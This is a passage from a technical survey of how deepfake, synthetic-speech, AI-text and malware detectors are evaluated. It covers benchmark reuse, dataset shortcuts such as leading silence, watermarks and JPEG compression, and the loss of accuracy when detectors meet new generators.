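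Garland (2026), in *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations*, objects that both sides assume a single known distribution of human writing, but a university has one essay from a student whose usual style it doesn't know. Suppose that 10% of students write within a total variation distance of 0.05 of a chatbot's output. A detector that catches 80% of machine essays must wrongly flag, on average, at least 10% × (0.80 − 0.05) = 7.5% of human ones, or 750 essays if 10,000 students each hand in their own work. Garland chose these numbers for illustration, and nobody has measured the true ones. But the argument doesn't depend on language models improving, and a better text-only detector would not avoid the problem.

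Schnell (2026), in *Who Wrote This?*, finds no contradiction between the 2023 papers by Sadasivan and colleagues and by Chakraborty and colleagues. The first describes what happens as the distributions of human and machine text move closer together, and the second describes how much evidence a detector can extract from whatever distance remains. Schnell adds that a longer text never makes the best detector worse, but length alone doesn't guarantee that the error falls towards zero.

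Both 2023 papers make an assumption that matters for unseen generators. The detector that reaches the limit compares a text's probability under the machine's distribution with its probability under the human one, so it has to know both distributions. Nobody knows the distribution of a generator that hasn't appeared yet. Without it, more samples can make the detector more confident in its answer whether or not that answer is right. In the toy example, about five of 50 images from an account using the new generator would contain the artefact, compared with about one in every 100 real photos, so pooling the account's images helps. If the generator left the artefact in fewer than 1% of its fakes, pooling would make the detector more confident that they were real.

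### Reusing a test set

Scores on a shared benchmark can also mislead when the generators stay the same. Chance slightly inflates the best score among many equally good detectors, and the inflation can be much larger if researchers design each detector after seeing how earlier ones scored. *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2014) formalized this problem. According to *The Benchmark Lottery* (2021), testing *i* models this way on *N* items can inflate the score by as much as the order of √(*i*/*N*).

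An analyst can produce an excess of this size without any knowledge of the subject. Suppose the analyst submits 100 lists of random guesses for 700 test videos, inverts the lists that score below half, and takes a majority vote for each video. The combined list would score about 62% on a test set with equal numbers of real and fake videos, and 50% on any new videos. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015) proposes a defence in which an algorithm controls the analyst's access to the test set. The algorithm reveals information from the test set only when a result there differs noticeably from the training data, adds noise, and stops answering after a fixed number of such cases.

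In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) checked whether years of reuse had done this kind of damage to two image-classification benchmarks. They repeated the original collection procedures as closely as they could, using the same image sources and similar labelling instructions, and gathered 2,000 new images for CIFAR-10 and 10,000 for ImageNet. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 on ImageNet, but the models' ranking hardly changed. Each point of improvement on the old test set corresponded to about 1.7 points on the new CIFAR-10 images and 1.1 on the new ImageNet images.

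Later models lost the least accuracy, though they had gone through more rounds of tuning and should have lost the most if overfitting to the test set had caused the drop. Recht and colleagues therefore attribute the drop to small differences in how people selected the images. When they built three new ImageNet test sets from the same pool and changed only how much labellers had to agree on an image, average accuracy varied by about 14 points. Their design can't exclude a form of overfitting that lowers every model's accuracy by the same amount.

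Other studies also found little overfitting to test data. The 2014 paper cited leaderboards on Kaggle, a site for data competitions, as clear proof of overfitting, but *Rip van Winkle's Razor* (2021) describes a later study of about a hundred Kaggle competitions that found little of it. In *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026) trained 36,000 models on five image and language datasets and chose their settings using either validation data or the test data itself. Choosing on the test data consistently inflated accuracy, but only slightly, and the rankings barely changed when they did this for every model.

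### Whether detection resembles ImageNet

Some of this reassurance applies to detection. Detectors trained on the same videos with similar networks are much alike, and *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) proposes similarity as a reason why reuse does less harm than the worst case. But *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* (2019) shows that a test set is harder to overfit when it has many classes, and detectors have only two, compared with a thousand in ImageNet. Detection test sets can also be much smaller. FaceForensics++ has 700 test videos, while the set that ImageNet researchers reuse has 50,000 images.

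The larger difference is in what changes between the old test and the new one. Recht and colleagues tried to keep the distribution fixed, and Fregonara and colleagues drew their validation and test items from one pool. Their results cover the advantage that comes from luck, but not the advantage a deepfake detector gets when its snapshot is chosen on Celeb-DF, using labelled fakes from the test generator.

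A ranking of models by accuracy can hold under a real change of distribution. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) found a strong correlation between accuracy on the original data and on shifted data for several tasks, including satellite and wildlife images, but a weaker one for some others, such as classifying tissue samples. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) shows that noisy labels together with irrelevant features can reverse the correlation, so that models that do better on the original data do worse on the shifted data. Both conditions are plausible in detection, because malware labels are noisy and several detection datasets contain shortcuts.

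Limited direct evidence suggests that detector rankings don't carry over reliably to new datasets. *Ensemble-Based Deepfake Detection* (2025) tested six published detectors on Celeb-DF and UADFV, neither of which was used to train them, and the detectors ranked differently on the two. Six detectors is a small sample, and detectors with close scores can swap places by chance. Even so, because the two rankings differ, a ranking on FaceForensics++ can match at most one of them.

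### What theory leaves to measurement

A low score on a new generator can mean that a detector's training data were inadequate or that its method can't represent the traces that matter. Once the generator exists, researchers can find out which by training the same kind of detector on labelled fakes from the old and new generators together. If it does well on both, the original training data were at fault. If it does badly even with plenty of examples, the method is probably at fault.

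*Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) describes a way to estimate accuracy on shifted data without labels for that data, which are often scarce. When accuracy on shifted data rises linearly with accuracy on the original data, the rate at which pairs of neural networks agree follows almost the same line, and agreement can be measured without labels. When the correlation for accuracy is weak, the one for agreement is weak too, which gives some warning that the estimate will fail. Relying on this method is risky for detectors, because two that learned the same artefact will agree that new fakes without it are real.

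All of these measurements need items from the new generator. Before it exists, any forecast has to assume that it will resemble earlier ones in some respect, and no theorem here establishes that it will. The closest substitute is to run cross-generator tests on as many existing generators as possible and record the gap for each.

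## Audits of the datasets: what detectors learn besides the fake

A test on a new generator measures how well a detector's training carries over, but a detector that relies on a shortcut may have learned very little about fakes. Researchers look for shortcuts by auditing a dataset, which requires only the data and a suspicion about which difference between the real and fake examples has nothing to do with fakery.

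### How an audit works

An auditor who suspects that the length of the pause before the first word reveals which recordings are fake can train a small model on that length alone. If the model does clearly better than guessing on the test set, the dataset contains a shortcut, although a given detector may not use it. To find out whether it does, the auditor deletes the pauses from the test recordings, or adds pauses to the class that lacks them, then runs the trained detector again and counts the predictions that change.

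Deleting a feature from only the test items measures how far an existing detector relies on it. Part of any rise in error may come from the editing itself, because the detector was not trained on edited recordings. Deleting the feature from the training data as well avoids this problem, but instead measures how well the same design performs when trained without the feature. A full audit tests all four combinations of edited and unedited training and test data.

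Another approach is to plant a cue on purpose. In *How to Construct Perfect and Worse-than-Coin-Flip Spoofing Countermeasures*, Shim, González Hautamäki and colleagues (2023) applied MP3 compression to only the real or only the fake recordings in ASVspoof 2019. When they compressed the same class in training and test, the equal error rate of a classical statistical detector fell from 7.92% to 0.00%. When they compressed one class in training and the other in the test, it rose to between 98% and 100%, so the detector ranked nearly every fake as more genuine than the real recordings. Adding noise had the same effect. Random changes in loudness changed little, leaving the error rate between 7.6% and 9.0% in every arrangement, probably because they separated the classes only loosely.

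### Silence in speech recordings

The replay recordings of ASVspoof 2017 are the earliest speech case. After researchers showed that digital silence could be used to identify genuine recordings, the organisers released a corrected version. Chettri and colleagues then inspected every training recording in that version by hand and found that some genuine recordings still began with digital silence. Clicks occurred at the start of 36% of genuine recordings and 2% of fakes. About 46% of the fakes contained a telephone dial tone in the first quarter of a second, and no genuine recording did. A program that labelled every recording with a dial tone as fake would catch almost half of the fakes in the training set but only 17% of those in the development set.

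In ASVspoof 2019, detectors can use the length of silence as a shortcut. In *Speech is Silver, Silence is Golden*, Müller, Dieckmann and colleagues (2021) noticed that genuine recordings have much longer silences at the start and end than most fakes. They think this is because developers of text-to-speech systems usually trim arbitrary pauses, which make training harder, so the finished system starts speaking at once. A small network that received only the length of the leading silence, in seconds, reached an equal error rate of 15.1% on the evaluation set, or about 85% accuracy. Its error rate was 31.1% on the development set, where the fakes come from the same six systems as the training fakes. The cue was therefore stronger for the newer systems in the evaluation set than for the ones the network had trained on.

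Müller and colleagues then trained three larger networks, with and without silence at the ends of all recordings. The table gives equal error rates in percent.

| Network | Silence kept: training generators | Silence kept: mostly new generators | Silence trimmed: training generators | Silence trimmed: mostly new generators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet | 7.1 | 5.9 | 8.8 | 27.2 |
| CNN with recurrent layers | 0.2 | 7.5 | 0.7 | 26.3 |
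| LSTM | 0.8 | 8.3 | 6.2 | 27.3 |

Without the silence, the networks still recognised most fakes from the systems they had trained on but did badly on fakes from new ones. The silence had made the transfer gap look small, because a cue that most of the old and new systems share can help a detector do well on a cross-generator test.

Two further checks support this interpretation. Feeding the networks random 2.4-second excerpts, which often miss the start of a recording, raised error rates on the evaluation set to between 19% and 25% without trimming. Short excerpts also contain less speech, which could account for some of the rise. Trimming only the test recordings raised the LSTM's error rate from 7.4% to 35.3%. Training RawNet2, an official baseline of the 2021 challenge, on trimmed recordings raised its error rate from 3.6% to 15.5%.

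The size of the effect varies between studies. In earlier experiments by Zhang, Li and colleagues, removing silence roughly doubled detectors' equal error rates, whereas it more than quadrupled RawNet2's. In *The Impact of Silence on Speech Anti-Spoofing* (2023), they also dispute that silence is merely a flaw in the dataset. They distinguish how much of a recording is silent from what the silence contains. Silence takes up about 40% of a typical genuine recording and much less of most text-to-speech output. Voice conversion starts from a real recording, so it preserves the pauses but can alter what they contain. Genuine pauses include breathing and small lip and throat noises, and some synthesis methods lose these or leave bursts of noise at the joins.

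The missing breath in the silences of fake speech is a real trace of synthesis, which makes it harder to decide what an auditor should remove. Müller and colleagues agree that a detector may legitimately use the content of silence. The length of the silence is a much poorer guide, since anyone can add a pause to a fake. The difference in silence between real and fake speech also varies by dataset. Zhang and colleagues found that speech generated with Tacotron2, a text-to-speech design, had much less silence than genuine speech in ASVspoof 2019 but about the same amount in another dataset.

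Trimming silence can also cause problems. Elabid and Arar (2026), in *Do Layer Rankings Survive Silence Trimming?*, note that a strict threshold may also cut quiet speech. Trimmed files are shorter, and many detectors pad short files with zeros to a fixed length. In WavLM, a widely used pre-trained speech network, this padding changes the features computed for the speech itself. In a sample of 500 files, the features of padded recordings differed from those of unpadded ones by 31% on average before trimming and by 44% after. An auditor who trims silence and then pads the files may therefore replace one artificial difference with another, so Elabid and Arar don't pad.

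### Silence in deepfake videos

Smeu, Boldisor and colleagues (2024), in *Circumventing shortcuts in audio-visual deepfake detection datasets with unsupervised learning*, examined FakeAVCeleb and AV-Deepfake1M, two of the most widely used datasets that combine fake images with fake sound. Fakes in both begin with a very brief silence that the real videos lack, and this silence alone separates fake from real almost perfectly. Existing detectors that use the sound did worse after the silence was removed.

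In ASVspoof 2019, a long silence at the start suggests a genuine recording, but in these two datasets it suggests a fake. A detector that relied on leading silence could therefore do worse than guessing when moved between ASVspoof 2019 and either of the others. Someone who saw only the low score might blame the new generators rather than the silence.

In *DeepFake Doctor*, Klemt, Segna and Rohrbach (2025) examined the silence separately for each type of manipulation. It appears in every FakeAVCeleb category with fake audio, whichever method altered the picture. One speech synthesiser made all of that audio. In a newer dataset, DeepSpeak v1, real and fake videos have similar silences, except that videos made with two lip-synchronisation methods are over-represented among those with the shortest silences. Klemt and colleagues also found that starting each training clip at a random point in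 the video makes a detector less dependent on the silence.

Klemt and colleagues found another fault in the standard way of testing on FakeAVCeleb. Researchers leave one manipulation out of the training data and test on it, but the usual categories count videos made with Wav2Lip, a lip-synchronisation program, as separate manipulations depending on whether the audio is real or fake. A detector can therefore train on Wav2Lip's images in one category and be tested on them in the other, supposedly unseen one. Klemt and colleagues propose leaving out everything made by a given program, or by a family of related programs.

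### Watermarks in synthetic speech

Some developers add an inaudible watermark to their synthetic speech so that others can identify it. Chatterbox, an open speech generator, adds one called PerTh to every clip by default. *The landscape of AI speech generation and deepfake detection* (2026) notes that it is hard to know how widely companies use such watermarks. Anyone who collects fakes from a generator that adds a watermark will get a dataset in which the watermark identifies the fake class.

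In *The Watermark Shortcut*, Müller and Debus (2026) trained two copies of the AASIST detector on ASVspoof 2019 with the silence trimmed, one with the original fakes and the other with the same fakes plus the PerTh watermark. They then varied the watermark in the test data. The table gives equal error rates in percent.

| Test data | Watermark on | Trained on unmarked fakes | Trained on marked fakes |
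|---|---|---|---|
| ASVspoof 2019 | fakes only | 10.7 | 0.7 |
| ASVspoof 2019 | nothing | 13.8 | 31.2 |
| ASVspoof 2019 | genuine speech only | 16.4 | 74.6 |
| ASVspoof 2019 | both | 12.9 | 17.4 |
| ASVspoof 2021 | nothing | 14.3 | 23.0 |
| In-the-Wild | nothing | 18.7 | 27.4 |

The detector that scored 0.7%, which would look excellent on a leaderboard, wrongly flagged 58% of genuine recordings once they carried the watermark, compared with 0.3% for the copy trained on unmarked fakes. A forger could escape detection by removing the watermark, and someone who wanted to discredit a real recording could add one.

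The last two rows show how much the shortcut hurts performance on other collections. Neither collection contains watermarks, and the two detectors differ only in their training fakes, so the loss of about nine points comes from the watermark in the training data. Audits can rarely isolate a shortcut's effect this cleanly, because researchers usually discover the shortcut in an existing dataset and have no copy without it.

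Müller and Debus also queried a commercial detector. Adding PerTh to 100 genuine English recordings raised the number it flagged from 4 to 13. The vendor confirmed that its training data included a lot of PerTh-marked speech. Removing the watermark from fakes made no difference, however, and the detector still caught nearly all of them. Their explanation is that a detector trained on far more data had learned real traces of synthesis as well as the watermark. The sample is small and covers only one product, but it suggests that a shortcut can cause false alarms without being necessary for detection. (Müller is also affiliated with Resemble AI, the company behind Chatterbox and PerTh.)

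Putting the watermark on half of each class in training removed the problem. The retrained detector's error rates were 14.4% on unmarked ASVspoof 2019 and 17.4% on In-the-Wild, close to those of the detector trained without watermarks.

### Compression and size in GenImage

GenImage combines photographs from ImageNet with fakes from eight image generators. Researchers usually train a detector on one generator's subset and test it on the others. *Fake or JPEG?* (Grommelt, Weiss and colleagues, 2024) identified two differences between the photographs and the fakes that are unrelated to generation. The photographs are JPEG files, which lose some detail and carry faint traces of compression, while the fakes are PNG files, which lose nothing. The fakes are also square, with a fixed size of 128 to 1,024 pixels a side depending on the generator, whereas most of the photographs are around 450 pixels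 a side.

When Grommelt and colleagues compressed the fakes lightly, at JPEG quality 95, average accuracy was 53.9%, and nearly all the errors were fakes labelled real. Compression might have destroyed the generators' traces, so this result alone doesn't prove that the detectors recognised JPEG files. They therefore also compressed real photographs of faces stored as PNG files. A detector trained on images from the generator Midjourney labelled 80.5% of the uncompressed photographs real, 94.8% at quality 95 and all of them at quality 60. Real photographs contain no generator traces, so compression itself made the detector more likely to label them real. Size also influenced the detectors, which did worst on photographs about as large as the fakes they had trained on.

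Grommelt and colleagues first trained the detectors only on photographs of JPEG quality 96, with fakes compressed to match. This made the detectors much more robust to compression but raised accuracy on unseen generators only marginally. They then also matched the sizes of the photographs and fakes, which they could do for the three generators that produce 512-pixel images. Average accuracy across the generators rose from 71.7% to 82.7% for ResNet50 and from 74.1% to 85.8% for Swin-T, both standard networks, although the training set had shrunk from about 320,000 images to 75,000.

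Matching the sizes probably doesn't account for the whole gain of 11 to 12 points. The second stage also balanced the subjects of the images, changed how the detector cropped them, and compressed the PNG test images to quality 96 so that the detector wouldn't be tested on a format missing from its training data. Grommelt and colleagues did not measure the effects of these changes separately.

Removing silence made scores worse on ASVspoof 2019, while removing the size difference between real and fake images made them better on GenImage. The results differ because the silence shortcut mostly holds for the test generators and the size shortcut often doesn't. Most of the speech systems in ASVspoof 2019 produce short silences, so a detector that uses silence also gains on new systems. Image size varies by generator, so a detector that has learned to associate 512-pixel images with fakes will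 be misled by 128-pixel fakes. When the training and test generators produced images of the same size, the correction lowered accuracy. Detectors trained on Stable Diffusion lost about seven points on Wukong, which also generates 512-pixel images.

By the same reasoning, removing the compression cue should have lowered scores, since all eight parts of GenImage have it. Grommelt and colleagues expected this and were surprised when scores rose slightly instead. One explanation they offer, but did not test, is that generators trained on JPEG photographs imitate JPEG traces. A detector may therefore have learned to tell real traces from imitations, which vary from one generator to the next.

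Besides GenImage, Grommelt and colleagues list five collections, including the ProGAN set, in which the photographs were mostly JPEGs and the fakes PNGs. The ProGAN photographs were later saved as PNGs, but the effects of the earlier compression remain. Compressing training images at random, a common precaution, narrows the difference but doesn't remove it, because the photographs are then compressed twice and the fakes once. *A Bias-Free Training Paradigm for More General AI-generated Image Detection* (2024) tests on a corrected sample of GenImage, and also on fakes generated from descriptions of the real images so that the two classes show similar things.

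### Simulated network traffic and Android malware

Security researchers met the same problem two decades earlier. In 1999, the US defence research agency DARPA sponsored a test of software that detects break-ins to computer networks. *The 1999 DARPA Off-Line Intrusion Detection Evaluation*, by Lippmann, Haines and colleagues, describes a test bed that simulated the traffic of a government site with hundreds of users. The researchers launched more than 200 attacks of 58 types against it. Real traffic contains private messages and passwords, so simulated traffic was the easiest to share.

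Mahoney and Chan (2003), in *An Analysis of the 1999 DARPA/Lincoln Laboratory Evaluation Data*, built a detector that they said "could not possibly work". It reads one byte of each packet that opens a connection, records which values occur in a week of attack-free traffic, and raises an alarm when a new value appears. Using the third byte of the sender's address, it found 79 of 177 attacks with 43 false alarms. The four best systems in the original evaluation found between 40% and 55% of the attacks they were designed to detect, with up to 100 false alarms.

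The one-byte detector worked because the simulated traffic was too regular. Only 29 outside addresses opened connections to the simulated site in the training weeks, so almost any new address belonged to an attacker. On a real university server, Mahoney and Chan counted 24,924. When they mixed the server's traffic into the DARPA data, the detector found no attacks.

Mahoney and Chan then ran five proper detectors on the mixed data. LERAD, which learns rules about connections, found 30 attacks instead of 87. They also judged whether each detection was plausible, for example whether a new address was a likely sign of that kind of attack. The plausible share rose from 56% to 83%, though they acknowledge that these judgements were partly subjective. The number of plausible detections fell from 49 to 25, so the lost shortcut doesn't account for the whole drop. Real traffic is more varied, which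 makes it harder to detect attacks by flagging unusual events. All the real traffic came from one server, so the figures could differ elsewhere.

In *Analysis of the 1999 DARPA/Lincoln Laboratory IDS Evaluation Data with NetADHICT*, Brown, Cowperthwaite and colleagues (2009) described the dataset as widely used despite its known artefacts, and found another artefact, extreme variation over time.

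For Android malware, where the apps are real, an audit has to look at how researchers chose and labelled them. Chow and colleagues found a gap between two collections from the same years, which could come from either the labelling rules or the sources, since both differed. The labelling rule could plausibly matter a good deal, because apps that only one or two scanners flag are often the hard cases, and discarding them makes the test easier.

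The mix of families can also shift a score without any change in the detector. Suppose a detector catches 99% of the apps in the four families that make up just over half of Drebin's malware, and 80% of the apps in every other family. It would catch about 90% of the malware in the dataset. If each of the 179 families counted equally, the figure would be about 80%, which is closer to what a user could expect once the four families had stopped circulating. These effects add to any errors in the dates or proportions of the test apps.

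### Training on real data only

Trimming the silence from FakeAVCeleb leaves any shortcut that nobody has found yet, so Smeu and colleagues proposed training only on real videos. Their detector learns how speech sounds and facial movements go together in real recordings, and gives a high score to videos in which the two fit badly. Since it never sees a fake in training, it can't learn that fakes start with silence. *SAVe* (2026) also describes an audio-visual detector trained only on real videos.

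Training only on ordinary data removes one source of shortcuts, but the DARPA case shows that another remains. Mahoney and Chan's one-byte detector was trained this way and still depended on a flaw in the dataset. It flagged whatever was new, and the simulation made harmless things, such as new visitors to a web server, look new. Smeu and colleagues' detector should be safer because it measures a particular relation between sound and picture instead of novelty in general, but it may miss a fake whose sound and picture fit together well.

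Giving up labelled fakes also reduces accuracy. *Generalizing Video DeepFake Detection by Self-generated Audio-Visual Pseudo-Fakes* (2026) adds its own imitation fakes to the training data for Smeu and colleagues' detector, after trimming the leading silence from training and test videos. With these fakes, the detector's AUC rose by 15.5 points when it was trained on FakeAVCeleb and tested on AV-Deepfake1M. Researchers can control what goes into imitation fakes, which makes an accidental shortcut less likely, although the procedure for making them could introduce one.

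### Length, topic and phrasing in HC3

An audit of HC3 could test several cues that a detector might learn, the most obvious being the difference in answer length. Topic is another, because the dataset has three human answers to each question from its Reddit forum but only about one from ChatGPT. By Guo and colleagues' counts, 88% of the English human answers come from the forum, compared with 62% of ChatGPT's (16,660 of 26,903). A program that labelled every answer to a forum question human and every other answer ChatGPT would have a balanced accuracy of 63%. Giving the human and ChatGPT answers to each question equal total weight would remove this cue. Formatting could be a third, since the human answers came from forum posts and wiki pages and all of ChatGPT's came from one website.

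Guo and colleagues ran one audit themselves, deleting phrases that give away the source, such as ChatGPT's "I'm sorry to hear that" and people's "Nope". Their neural detector's score hardly changed, so it didn't need those phrases, but it may still have relied on the length, topic and layout of the answers rather than on anything general about machine-written text. A stricter audit would be to ask ChatGPT for answers as short as the human ones, keep one human and one ChatGPT answer per question, strip the formatting, and retrain the detector.

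### Whether a shortcut matters on other data

Elabid and Arar trained a small classifier on each of the 12 layers of WavLM, a network whose layers each produce a different representation of a recording. They left WavLM itself unchanged and trained the classifiers on ASVspoof 2019 with and without silence at the ends of the recordings. On the ASVspoof 2019 evaluation set, trimming only the test recordings raised the error rate of the classifiers trained with silence by 6.3 to 19.9 points, depending on the layer. A drop in score after trimming doesn't measure how much a detector's performance depends on silence elsewhere.

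They also tested the same classifiers on In-the-Wild, a collection of real and fake recordings of public figures from public sources. For layers 6, 8 and 9, training on trimmed audio lowered the error rate there, even on untrimmed recordings, so removing the shortcut from the training data improved transfer. For layers 3 to 5, trimming the test recordings helped only if the training recordings had also been trimmed, so an audit of one layer would have been misleading about the others.

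The silence cue is much weaker in In-the-Wild. Elabid and Arar report that Xiao and colleagues compared how two other speech networks respond to fake and genuine speech. Differences related to silence explained 13–14% of the contrast on ASVspoof 2019 but only 0.3–0.5% on In-the-Wild. A detector that depends on silence therefore has little evidence to use there, but one that has also learned other traces may lose very little.

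A detector that avoids a shortcut may still transfer poorly. *Investigating Self-supervised Representations For Audio-visual Deepfake Detection* reports that detectors built on pre-trained audio and video networks mostly responded to meaningful parts of a video and not to the silence at its start, but still had difficulty with deepfakes circulating in the real world.

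## Transfer experiments with fake images, video and speech

Cleaning a dataset removes only the known shortcuts, and the detector still has to work on generators newer than the dataset. The first large transfer experiment on generated images had encouraging results, but they soon failed to hold for newer generators.

### From ProGAN to diffusion models

Wang and colleagues trained a standard image classifier on fakes from ProGAN alone and tested it on ten other generators. During training they randomly blurred and compressed some of the images to imitate what happens to images online. When they applied blurring and compression each to about a tenth of the images, average precision over the ten unseen generators was about 92%, where guessing gives 50%. Average precision was 99.6% on StyleGAN, whose network structure resembles ProGAN's, and 99.1% on StyleGAN2, which was released after they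 first wrote the paper.

Results varied widely between generators, which the averages don't show. When the detector was trained without blurring and compression, the average was still about 89%, but average precision on GauGAN, which turns rough layouts into realistic images, fell from 89.5% to 67.0%. On SAN, a network that sharpens low-resolution photos, it rose from 70.5% to 93.6%. SAN's output differs from a real photo only in the finest detail, and a detector trained on blurred images probably learns to ignore such detail. Whether blurring and compression helped therefore depended on the generator in the test, which a developer can't know in advance.

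Wang and colleagues expected their result to hold for future generators that used similar building blocks. Even in 2020, though, their detector did no better than guessing on faces altered with a warping tool in Photoshop. The building blocks then changed as diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it in many small steps, became a standard way to generate images.

In *Towards Universal Fake Image Detectors that Generalize Across Generative Models*, Ojha, Li and Lee (2023) showed that a classifier trained on older generators such as ProGAN fails on diffusion images. It had learned to recognise the old generator's traces and labelled every image without them real, including images from other generators. Jia, Yuan and colleagues (2026) report in *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* that the 2020 detector classifies 76.0% of images correctly on its original test generators,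 52.8% on the test set from Ojha's team and 53.3% on GenImage. Its average precision on the Ojha set is 67.5%, so it still ranks fakes somewhat above real images, and some of the drop in accuracy comes from a decision threshold that no longer fits.

Ojha's team proposed fitting only a simple classifier on top of features from CLIP, a network trained to match images with captions. This detector reached 86.7% on their test set but 70.6% on GenImage. Jia and colleagues list two later detectors, SAFE and CoDA, with accuracies above 95% on both sets. But the designers of SAFE and CoDA could see how earlier detectors had done on those sets. In *REALIS*, Gushchin, Abud and colleagues (2026) ran several published detectors on a new collection that covers 42 text-to-image generators. SAFE's AUC fell from 0.891 on GenImage to 0.469 on the hardest part of the new collection, and the AUC of another detector,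 RINE, fell from 0.973 to 0.547.

### Separating the generator from the collection

In *Improving Generalization of Deepfake Detection with Data Farming and Few-Shot Learning*, Korshunov and Marcel compared five deepfake collections and found that accuracy dropped significantly when they trained on one and tested on another. DeeperForensics was by far the hardest test, even though it reuses the source videos of FaceForensics++. This suggests that the fakes made it difficult, but the study didn't vary the fakes and the source videos separately.

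In *DF40*, Yan, Yao and colleagues (2024) collected fakes from 40 methods. Of these, 10 swap faces, 13 reenact them (keeping the person but changing expression or pose), 12 synthesise an entire face and 5 edit attributes such as age. The team ran 31 of the methods on the people in both FaceForensics++ and Celeb-DF, and fine-tuned the face-synthesis models on each collection's real videos so that the synthetic faces would resemble the real ones. This let them vary the type of fake and the collection separately.

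The table gives the AUC of Xception, the baseline. Each row shows a detector trained on one type of fake made from FaceForensics++ videos.

| Trained on | Swaps, FaceForensics++ | Reenactment, FaceForensics++ | Synthetic faces, FaceForensics++ | Swaps, Celeb-DF | Reenactment, Celeb-DF | Synthetic faces, Celeb-DF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swaps | 0.991 | 0.892 | 0.810 | 0.922 | 0.657 | 0.642 |
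| Reenactment | 0.838 | 0.996 | 0.670 | 0.481 | 0.857 | 0.369 |
| Synthetic faces | 0.665 | 0.807 | 0.999 | 0.586 | 0.594 | 0.983 |

Averaged over the three detectors, AUC is 0.995 when the type of fake and the collection are both the same as in training. It falls to 0.921 on a new collection with familiar methods, and to 0.780 on a new type of fake in the familiar collection. When both change, it is 0.555, barely better than guessing.

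The combined loss in AUC points is larger than the sum of the two separate losses. This doesn't prove that the two changes make each other worse, because AUC is insensitive near 1. A detector that separates the classes by a wide margin can lose much of that margin with almost no change in AUC, which falls noticeably only when a second change removes most of what remains. Either way, testing each change alone underestimates the drop in AUC when both happen at once, as they usually do in practice.

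The drop in performance on a new type of fake also depends on the direction of transfer. Detectors trained on swaps score 0.810 on synthetic faces, while those trained on synthetic faces score 0.665 on swaps. Yan and colleagues suggest that this depends on how much of the picture is fake. Some swaps alter only the face and others regenerate the whole frame, so training on swaps covers both local and global traces. A detector trained on wholly synthetic images may rely on traces throughout the image and miss a fake confined to the face. When they plotted such a detector's internal features, images with only a fake face or mouth lay close to the real ones, which fits the explanation but doesn't test it directly.

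### AUC below 0.5

The reenactment detector has an AUC of 0.369 on synthetic faces from Celeb-DF, so it usually gives a real face a higher fake score than a synthetic one. A detector that had found nothing useful would have an AUC of about 0.5. This one responds to a difference between the classes, but on this dataset it associates that difference with the wrong class.

Reversing the Xception detector's output would raise its AUC to 0.631. But the user would need labelled fakes from the new source to know to do this, and the same reversal would lower the AUC on FaceForensics++ from 0.670 to 0.330. The CLIP detector trained on reenactment also fell below chance. Its AUC on synthetic faces dropped from 0.798 in the familiar collection to 0.209 in the new one, a larger drop than Xception's.

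StyleCLIP, a face-editing method, was an extreme case among the nine methods that Yan and colleagues used only for testing, with real images from other datasets. The reenactment detector's AUC on it was 0.006, so it rated nearly every fake as more likely to be genuine than nearly every real photo. Yan and colleagues traced this to sharpness. The real FaceForensics++ videos contain more fine detail than the reenactment fakes, so the detector apparently learned to treat a lack of detail as a sign of a fake. StyleCLIP's images contain more fine detail than the real photos in that test. Yan and colleagues offer this explanation only for StyleCLIP, so the reversal on Celeb-DF may have a different cause.

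This shortcut resembles those that audits uncover, but DF40 found it through a transfer test. A score near 0.5 doesn't help identify a shortcut, because the detector could be using no relevant cues or several cues could be cancelling out.

### More elaborate detectors and more varied training

Four of the detectors in the DF40 experiments add specialised components to Xception, and their designers had reported better results than plain Xception on older datasets. In DF40, they did about as well as plain Xception. When trained on face swaps and tested on all three types of fake from Celeb-DF, they averaged between 0.714 and 0.747, while Xception averaged 0.740 and CLIP averaged 0.814.

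Training Xception on more varied data didn't help either. When Yan and colleagues trained it on swaps, reenactment and synthetic faces together, its AUC on the Celeb-DF swaps was 0.752, compared with 0.922 after training on swaps alone. On synthetic faces, its AUC fell from 0.983 to 0.681. A large version of CLIP trained on the same mixture averaged 0.898 over twelve test sets, compared with 0.644 for Xception. However, *Community Forensics* (Park and Owens, 2025) found that detectors transfer better as the number and variety of training generators grow, so the benefit of variety may depend on the network being trained.

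### Speech

Speech researchers have also tested new generators and new recording conditions, but in separate studies. On ASVspoof 2019, where the generators change but the recording conditions don't, Müller and Dieckmann's team measured error rates below 9% on familiar generators and about 27% on mostly new ones after trimming the silence.

In *Does Audio Deepfake Detection Generalize?*, Müller, Czempin and colleagues (2022) rebuilt twelve speech detector designs because the published detectors differed in preprocessing and tuning. They trained all twelve on ASVspoof 2019 under uniform conditions, then tested them on In-the-Wild, a separate collection they had assembled from 37.9 hours of recordings of celebrities and politicians, 17.2 hours of them fake. Error rates rose by up to 1,000%.

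A relative increase in error depends heavily on the starting rate. An increase of 1,000% turns an error rate of 3% into 33%, which is very poor but still better than guessing. Müller and Czempin's team suggest that researchers had fitted their designs too closely to ASVspoof. Other causes are possible, because In-the-Wild differs from ASVspoof in almost every respect. Its fakes come from other, mostly unidentified synthesis systems, and its genuine speech was recorded at public appearances instead of in a sound-treated room.

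### New fakes of the same people

All the fakes in Celeb-DF come from one face-swap method. *Celeb-DF++* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) keeps the real videos of 59 celebrities and increases the number of forgery methods to 22: eight that swap faces, seven that reenact them and seven "talking-face" methods that animate a face to match a soundtrack. The paper tests 24 published detectors, trained on FaceForensics++, on both versions. Because both versions have the same real videos, the difference in scores comes from the fakes.

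The average AUC per video fell from 80.9% to 73.8%. The drop was very uneven:

| Detector | Year | Celeb-DF | Celeb-DF++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xception | 2019 | 81.6 | 79.1 |
| RECCE | 2022 | 82.3 | 80.8 |
| ProDet | 2024 | 92.6 | 73.6 |
| Forensics Adapter | 2025 | 95.7 | 75.1 |
| Effort | 2025 | 93.8 | 85.1 |

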